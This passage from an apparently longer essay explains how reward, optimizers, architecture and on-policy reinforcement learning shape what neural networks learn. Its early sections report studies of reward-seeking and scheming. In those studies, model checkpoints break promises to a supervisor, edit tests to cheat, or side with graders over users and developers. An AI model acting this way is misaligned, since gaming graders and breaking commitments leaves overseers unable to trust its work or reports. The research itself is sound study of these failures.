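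*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with a very simple simulated policy. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions could also have a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the change closely matched the Price equation. If no action had the trait at the start, its frequency could not change. Reward-seeking could spread in the same way if the model sometimes reasons about its grader and this reasoning is correlated with higher scores.

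*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

As a toy example, suppose that in every environment a model is initially 1,024 times as likely to use a habit specific to that environment as to reason about the grader, and that both strategies earn reward. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of every strategy that would have earned reward in it. Reasoning about the grader therefore gains strength in every round, while a habit gains strength only in rounds from its own environment.

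| Environments | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for reasoning about the grader | Final strength of the habit relative to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 to 32 |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with its own toy model, finds a similar trade-off, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very improbable. Both results assume that what a model learns about pleasing graders in one environment helps it in the others. If that learning transfers poorly, variety helps reward-seeking much less.

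Training on levels with the coin in different places would have helped the CoinRun agents, because such levels penalize running to the end. But varied training does not distinguish a model whose goal is to do the task from one whose goal is to please the grader. Both succeed in every environment as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

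*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the training objective from models' goals by changing what the models believed. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour when that belief changes, whereas a model that follows its developers' wishes should do so only if its beliefs about those wishes change too.

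The simplest method would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice, so it sought reward by appearing not to. Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs through further training:

1. They described two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
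2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it, since a model might simply have imitated that.
3. They trained one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

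The experiment needs an opposing party. In preliminary experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, so it used comprehensions.

If *R*₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the rate when the other party does, the measure of reward-seeking is

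Δ = log(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂))

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. This scale allows rare or nearly universal features to be compared with features of intermediate frequency.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For instance, when the version trained to please the grader had to choose between the grader and users, how often it used comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two worlds. On the three other sets of tasks, the exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well of the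 three.

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Besides comprehensions, the team tested choices of quotation marks and error handling, and they compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about broken promises, but smaller and less certain on two other sets.

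The broken-promise task also tested something more serious than style. The model needs a certain tool to finish a program, but must first promise a supervisor never to use it. In one world the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The two checkpoints broke their promise at these rates, each measured on about 300 attempts:

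| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log scale above, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The table contains one comparison for each of Mayr's questions. The two copies of the late checkpoint had the same reinforcement learning and differed only in the documents they were given afterwards, so the difference between 87 and 9 per cent is evidence about how the model chooses. The increase from 16 to 78 points appears between checkpoints with different amounts of training, which makes it evidence about how the model came to choose that way.

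The 87 per cent is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make the model more deceptive. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. That would make sense if the checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. The average difference in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something more general than that one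 way of cheating.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of one model. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found them inadequate. Better absorption should also have increased the differences between the other parties, but those changed little. Other limits are harder to remove. Retraining a model on millions of words may change more than the intended belief, and most of the tasks were short. The team also had to adjust the documents and training method extensively before the results became reliable, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

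*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may not have worked on that model. Either way, reinforcement learning does not always produce a measurable preference for the grader.

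### Evidence that a network pursues reward

A high score in training is very weak evidence that reward is a network's goal, since every motive that training favours leads to a high score. Cheating is only slightly better evidence, because a model may have learned to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without any concept of a grader.

A model's written reasoning is more informative. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints mentioned their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39 to 42 per cent. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning does not always match its behaviour.

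Changing the model's belief while keeping its earlier training the same, as in the broken-promise task, gives much stronger evidence, because the model's actual past rewards cannot explain the difference. It shows that a belief about the grader is one of the proximate causes of the behaviour. Researchers can also look for that belief inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5 in which changing the model's activity to oppose its representation of the grader altered its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A robot with only a rubbish-grabbing circuit would have no such representation to change.

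Neither experiment shows whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer would also do what it believed the grader rewarded, as long as it expected the grader to affect its future. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to make the model believe that a high score no longer protected its other aims, for example because developers would retrain it if it scored well. A model that wanted only the score should still pursue it, while a schemer should have a reason to stop.

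## How architecture and optimizer bias what training finds

When several motives earn the same reward, the reward alone cannot determine which of them a network acquires. Similarly, in ordinary training on data, a network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights fit equally well but can produce different outputs for inputs outside the data. The architecture and the optimizer partly determine which of these settings training reaches. **Inductive bias** is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It is the counterpart of developmental bias, which makes some arrangements of mammal teeth more likely to arise than others before selection acts.

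### Three answers from one data point

A model with two weights can show the effect. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 2) with desired output 5. The squared error is zero whenever *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, which is true of infinitely many pairs of weights. Suppose both weights start at zero and training takes very small steps.

- **Gradient descent.** The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so *w*₂ always changes twice as fast as *w*₁. Training stops at (1, 2), because 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.
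- **Sign-based descent.** This optimizer uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. The two weights stay equal and stop at (5/3, 5/3).
- **Gradient descent with a different architecture.** Write each weight as a difference of squares, *w*₁ = *u*₁² − *v*₁² and *w*₂ = *u*₂² − *v*₂², and train the four new numbers instead. The model can still represent exactly the same functions. But the slope for *u*₁ is now the slope for *w*₁ times 2*u*₁, so a number that is already large grows faster. If all four numbers start at 0.01, *u*₂ pulls away before *u*₁ has grown much, and training ends near (0.016, 2.492). The closer the start is to zero, the closer the result is to (0, 2.5).

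All three results fit the data, but they give different predictions for the new input (2, 0):

| Method | Final weights | Prediction for (2, 0) | What is as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2 | The sum of the squared weights |
| Sign-based descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 10/3 | The largest weight |
| Difference of squares, starting near zero | (0, 2.5) | 0 | The sum of the weights' absolute values |

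*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2019) analyses the difference-of-squares architecture for any number of weights. It shows that the starting values also matter, because large ones lead to the same solution as ordinary gradient descent. In this example, starting all four numbers at 1 gives about (0.92, 2.04), and starting them at 10 gives almost exactly (1, 2).

The training objective explains why all three models satisfy *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, but not why one predicts 0 for (2, 0) and another predicts 10/3. Those predictions have a "how come?" explanation, which is the route training took, but no "what for?" explanation, because training did not reward any particular answer to that input.

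### Optimizers and what networks learn

Adam, a common optimizer for language models, resembles sign-based descent. It divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's recent size, so its first step depends only on the gradient's sign. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on points from two classes. One class formed a single cluster, and the other formed two, stacked vertically. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the points' horizontal position. Adam learned a bent boundary that was closer to the ideal one. For a simplified version of the problem, Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the straight boundary and sign-based descent learns the bent one.

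The bent line was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate on new points of the same kind. The difference was larger when the test data changed. In another experiment, networks learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Every zero had a red patch in the corner and every other digit a green one, so a network could fit the training images by colour or by shape. When the colours were swapped in the test images, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples) classified 66.6 per cent of them correctly, and the one trained with Adam 86 per cent.

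Networks trained with Adam still tended to rely on easy rules. In one experiment, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or lorry, and the vehicle determined the right answer. When the two disagreed, networks trained with either Adam or SGD mostly followed the digit. In the worst-affected group, accuracy was about 14 per cent with Adam and 1 per cent with SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues also note that a preference for simple rules can help when the test data resemble the training data.

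The choice of optimizer can affect a network's internal representations as well as its accuracy. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave networks identical starting weights and trained them on three scrambled versions of the same digit images, one after another. Networks trained with the optimizer Shampoo developed internal representations with fewer dimensions than those trained with SGD or a variant of Adam, and forgot less of the earlier versions. Shampoo adjusts each weight's update for the way other weights affect its gradient, much as the covariance between neighbouring teeth redirects the effect of selection. Pascanu and colleagues present these small experiments as illustrations of a position, not as a general ranking of optimizers.

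*Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, reports that the optimizer can determine which function a network learns even when the test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

### Simplicity bias before training

The architecture favours some functions before training starts. For example, a single unit might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them make the unit output 0 for every input, and four make it output 1 for every input. Only one makes it output 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. A setting picked at random therefore has a 16 in 27 chance of making the unit ignore its inputs.

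Large networks have a similar tendency, known as **simplicity bias**. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that it follows an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly one can describe an object:

P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

Here P(*f*) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function *f*, and K(*f*) is the complexity of *f*, roughly the length of its shortest description. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so researchers estimate it from how far a standard method can compress the list of the function's outputs. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f* (this *b* is unrelated to the one in the single unit). The constant *a* sets how quickly the bound falls as complexity rises, and *b* shifts the whole bound up or down. The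 symbol ≲ means "at most, approximately". Because the formula gives only an upper bound, it rules out complex functions being common but allows simple ones to be rare. If *a* is 1, ten extra units of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 1,024.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, explain why the speed of this fall matters. They studied functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and allow about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner with no preference among them would almost always end up with a complex one. In a typical network, however, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity.

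If the bias were slightly weaker, with P(*f*) falling only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

### How closely training follows the initial bias

If training only ruled out functions that do not fit the data, the initial bias would determine the rest. In symbols, the probability of a function *f* that fits the training data *S* would be

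P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*)

where P(*S*) is the total initial probability of all the functions that fit. In the example of the single unit, suppose the only training example says that the input (1, 1) should give 1. Ten of the 27 settings fit, and four of those ten output 1 for every input. Picking at random among the settings that fit would produce that constant function 40 per cent of the time.

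Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether real training behaves like this. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones until it classified 10,000 training images correctly, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. They also estimated how often each set of labels would occur if someone kept drawing random weights until a network fitted the training images. Sampling this way would take far too long, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

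There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both training and random sampling. The two methods' probabilities for these labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the new images on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Results from Adam and several other optimizers agreed with random sampling about as closely, with small differences between optimizers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias.

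In the 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues also changed the initial bias. In networks whose non-linear step is an S-shaped curve, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens simplicity bias. The researchers trained networks with strong and weak bias on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other half. Both kinds fitted the training half perfectly. On the test half, the networks with weaker bias made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The researchers could also predict how complex the learned functions would be from the initial bias combined with the data.

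This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the result changed too. The experiment does not completely isolate the initial bias, since a wider range of starting weights also changes where gradient descent begins and how it moves. Mingard and colleagues accept that optimizers can add useful biases, and suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from such biases.

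### What the optimizer adds

Researchers can measure the optimizer's contribution by comparing a trained network with one found by drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) reports that making networks wider improved those trained with SGD but left the randomly sampled ones mostly unaffected. Random sampling becomes impractical as the training set grows, so this comparison covered only two-way classification with very few examples.

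Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate the result of guessing on larger datasets. They studied networks whose weights could take only two values. One of these networks, which had to recognize ten different digits, reached these accuracies on new images:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Difference |
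|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

Gradient descent's lead was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all six combinations of architecture and dataset that Pakman and colleagues tried. This may help explain why Mingard and colleagues found such close agreement with 10,000 images. But gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead with 600 images, so the optimizer was adding something beyond the architecture and data.

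How much the optimizer contributes to generalization also depends on the architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved this in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) for matrix factorization, a simplified model that has to recover a table of numbers with a simple hidden structure from a few measurements. As the model gets wider, guessing weights until some fit the data becomes no better than ignoring the data, although earlier work had shown that gradient descent generalizes well there. As a linear version gets deeper, guessing becomes perfect. A claim that "the architecture" or "the optimizer" explains why networks generalize is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the network and the amount of data.

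### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

The bound on P(*f*) also applies to evolution, with genomes in place of weights and biological forms in place of functions. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, used it to explain why so many biological structures are symmetric. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis co-authored this paper and both of the Mingard studies.

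Their clearest evidence comes from a simulation. Each genome specified a set of square tiles and which of their edges stuck together, and the tiles then assembled themselves into a shape. Selection favoured shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. The 17 most symmetric ones made up just over a millionth of the total but accounted for about 30 per cent of the outcomes.

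A symmetric shape reuses the same few kinds of edge, so less of the genome has to be exactly right and more genomes produce the shape. Random mutation therefore produces it more often, and it has more chances to spread. Selection explains why the populations evolved 16-tile shapes rather than 15-tile ones, but not why those shapes were symmetric, because symmetric and lopsided 16-tile shapes were equally fit.

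Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern in nature. Protein complexes (groups of protein molecules that bind together) are far more symmetric than the set of all possible complexes. For RNA molecules 30 units long, about three million folded structures are possible, but a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603. A structure's frequency in the database correlated well with how often random sequences fold into it. Selection also acts on these molecules, so the correlation suggests that bias in what mutation produces can matter a great deal even when fitness varies.

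In their later *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston and colleagues call this developmental bias and agree with their critics that asymmetry often has advantages, for example in brains. They predict that older forms should tend to be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to simplify. The evidence is weaker for whole organisms. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-generated figures based on a simplified picture of development, but predicts that clear evidence from real developing organisms will be harder to obtain. Johnston and colleagues also think the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes.

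They compare their results directly with the training of neural networks, because in both cases a search finds much the same things as random sampling. The comparison works better for the architecture than for the optimizer. Unlike a population, gradient descent does not have to wait for a rare solution to arise by chance, and with 30 training images it found much better solutions than random sampling typically would.

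### One cause with two roles

An optimizer takes no part in a forward pass, so deleting Adam after training does not change the network's outputs. The optimizer affects the network only through its training, as does the weight decay that favoured the general circuit in the grokking networks.

The architecture is a proximate cause of the output because it determines how the weights and the input combine in every forward pass. It is also an ultimate cause of the mechanism because it helped determine which weights training found. The rules by which tiles stick together have the same two roles in the simulation, since they assemble each shape and also make symmetric shapes more common over the generations.

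This is consistent with the lean version of Mayr's distinction, which separates proximate questions from ultimate ones but lets one fact help answer both. It would break the distinction if no cause could be both proximate and ultimate. For modular addition, the general circuit's efficiency helped answer both questions.

The two-weight example shows that the architecture used in training can explain a model's weights without being part of how the model works. After training the difference-of-squares model, a programmer could work out the final weights, 0.016 and 2.492, and type them into the plain two-weight model, which would then give the same output for every input. The plain model doesn't use the squares, but they still explain why its weights are not 1 and 2.

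Mayr's exclusion of proximate causes from ultimate explanations is harder to defend. The update for *u*₁ contains the factor 2*u*₁, which comes from the formula the model uses to compute its output. Gradient descent always calculates updates by differentiating the network's computation. So an explanation of why training produced one mechanism rather than another may have to include how the network was computing its output at each training step.

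The architecture resembles the seasons in the warbler's case in one respect, since ordinary training changes the weights and leaves the architecture alone. A defender of the exclusion could reply that it is therefore only a background condition, but whether something counts as background depends on the comparison. The oxygen in the burnt shed would have been part of the explanation if the shed next door had been full of nitrogen. Similarly, the architecture is background when two networks of the same design learn different frequencies for modular addition, but it is part of the explanation when measurements classify networks with adjustable attention as clocks and networks without it as pizzas.

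Researchers usually can't move a large network's trained weights into a different architecture as easily as they can in the two-weight model. They can still study what a component does in the trained network separately from how it affects training, as with syntactic attention, by comparing a network that had the component removed after training with one trained without it.

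## Reinforcement learning on a network's own outputs

In pretraining, the text stays the same however well or badly the network predicts it, whereas in reinforcement learning the network learns from its own attempts. Engineers call this **on-policy** training when the current version of the network generates the attempts. Each step feeds the next:

weights at step *t* → attempts at step *t* → scores → weights at step *t* + 1 → attempts at step *t* + 1

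The problems and the grader usually stay fixed, but the network's attempts affect how its weights change, and the weights determine its next attempts. Earthworms similarly alter the soil that later earthworms live in. Lewontin's second equation, in which organisms help to change their own environment, therefore fits this kind of training better than the one-way version that suits the warbler.

### Learning to choose between two actions

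Suppose a network can take one of two actions, and takes the better one with probability *p*. This probability depends on one adjustable number *z*, called a logit:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The better action earns reward *r*₁ and the other earns *r*₂. Under the simplest reinforcement learning update, taking the better action raises *z* by *r*₁(1 − *p*) times the learning rate, and taking the other lowers it by *r*₂*p* times the learning rate. These events have probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, so the expected gradient on *z* is

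*p* × *r*₁(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × *r*₂*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

This is the covariance between reward and taking the better action, which is also the selection term in the Price equation. If the rewards differ by 1, the gradient is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at *p* = 0.01, so *z* rises about 25 times more slowly. This is because the network seldom tries the better action, and training can only reward what the network tries. Raising *p* from 1 to 10 per cent takes nearly nine-tenths of the training needed to raise it from 1 to 50 per cent.

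Training on a fixed dataset has the opposite effect. If every example showed the better action, gradient descent on the usual loss would push *z* up in proportion to 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 at *p* = 0.01 and 0.5 at *p* = 0.5. The push is strongest when the network is least likely to choose the better action, whereas in reinforcement learning a network that rarely chooses that action is pushed only weakly toward it.

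GRPO, an algorithm used in much of the research on language models, narrows this gap. It generates a group of attempts at each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. With large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, the gradient becomes the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), and the 25-fold difference shrinks to about fivefold. But if every attempt in a group fails, all the adjusted rewards are zero and the network learns nothing from that group. At *p* = 0.01, this happens to about 85 per cent of groups of 16.

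### Habits from before reinforcement learning

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed the starting probability directly. They rewarded models only for producing a film quotation about a box of chocolates. Models first trained to produce the quotation soon did so reliably, while models first trained to avoid it never produced it, so they received no reward and learned nothing. Among unmodified models, one that started at about 3.5 per cent made no visible progress for 40 steps and then succeeded, and one that started at about 0.5 per cent failed. Those two models also differed in size, so the deliberate changes are better evidence.

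Useful habits of reasoning have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B only 30.

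Before this training, Qwen already checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama briefly on written solutions that displayed these four habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong but displayed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders did not help.

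When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. The earlier training had provided the range of habits, but the reward still affected which ones became stronger.

### Random rewards

If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are equal on average and the expected gradient in the two-action example is zero. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, equivalent to coin tosses, and its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

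Part of the gain comes from Qwen writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers and predicted the code's output, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with random rewards, more than 90 per cent of its answers contained code. Shao and colleagues also tested models without this training by making them begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Writing more code can therefore improve Qwen's score without any new mathematical skill.

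Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code under random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move from its value when the network generated the attempts. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so clipping never restricts its rise. Clipping can therefore favour what the network already does most. When they switched clipping off, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

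Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping. They argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most attempts are already correct. In support, they report gains in a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

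A third explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. Neither reproduced any on a newer benchmark. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards produced steady gains but random ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes most of the MATH-500 effect to memorized answers. Chen and colleagues' result with a Llama model does not rule this explanation out because, as they note, both its base model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

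Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected text. Each checkpoint generated a set of attempts, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. The average gains over 16 runs, in percentage points, were:

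| Source of the attempts | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

This experiment breaks the feedback loop between weights and data by keeping the attempts fixed while the weights change. The rows show that the result depends on which network produced the attempts, and the columns show that it also depends on which network learns from them. The current weights therefore affect training both by producing the data and by determining what an update does.

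Luck plays a large part in these averages. In the best run, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent using attempts from the earlier one, which solved only 2.5 per cent of the problems. In a separate experiment where models learned from their own attempts, the average effect of random rewards on 12 later checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points. This instability may explain why Wu and colleagues found no reliable benefit on new arithmetic problems.

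The prompts matter as well. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem. A checkpoint that began at 20.5 per cent reached 68.5 per cent in its best run. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards can help on a narrow set of prompts where a model already tends to be right, but degrade its abilities on a broad set.

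A 2026 review, *Checking the Checkers*, still describes the cause of these gains as an open question. I think contamination probably explains much of Qwen's result on MATH-500, while the OLMo experiments show a real but erratic effect that needs another explanation. Whichever explanation is right, the increase in Python under random rewards resembles the spread of pale feet on the island, because containing code did not make an answer more likely to be rewarded.

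### Adding abilities or amplifying them

If reinforcement learning depends so heavily on what a network already does, it may never add anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

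pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose training makes a model much better at one problem and slightly worse at another:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model does better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The base model solved 25 especially hard problems from another benchmark, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

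Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve. The two-action example suggests this is because written solutions can show a network steps that it would almost never try by itself, whereas on-policy training can reinforce only the steps that the network tries.

Later results partly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. The paper counts this as a modest gain in reasoning. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their conclusion.

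The kind of reward can also change the answer. Clay and colleagues report that models can learn behaviours they almost never produced at first if the reward gives partial credit. Suppose a sentence has ten words and the network gets each one right with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It produces the whole sentence once in ten billion attempts, so a reward for only the complete sentence is useless. If each correct word earns a reward, each correct word's logit has a gradient of 0.09 from the start. Once each word has a probability of 0.9, the network produces the full sentence 35 per cent of the time.

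Every step in that example amplifies something the network already did, yet the result is new for all practical purposes, so the distinction between adding and amplifying is less clear-cut than it seems. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could produce any solution within the length limit. Whether an ability counts as new then depends on how many attempts one allows. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that training may produce new behaviour mainly on problems just beyond what the base model can do.

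### Which of Mayr's claims survive

Dickins and Barton's reply about the peacock also applies to on-policy training, since the loop unrolls into a sequence of ordinary steps. However, the reward function alone no longer explains the result. Qwen and Llama trained on the game Countdown with the same reward and algorithm, but Qwen reached 60 per cent and Llama 30. Their behaviour before training explains much of the difference. The reward can still explain differences between runs that start from the same model, such as Qwen's gains on MATH-500 of 29.1 points with one reward and 21.4 with another.

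The attempts at step 100 come from the weights at step 100, so how the network reasons at that point helps to determine what it learns next. A defender of Mayr could treat the starting habits as given, much as a biologist can begin with soil that earlier worms have already altered, but this works only for the first step. A full explanation of each later step must also include how the network reasoned at that step.

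On-policy training therefore does not fit the picture of an independent environment shaping a passive organism, which adds to the case against Mayr's exclusion.

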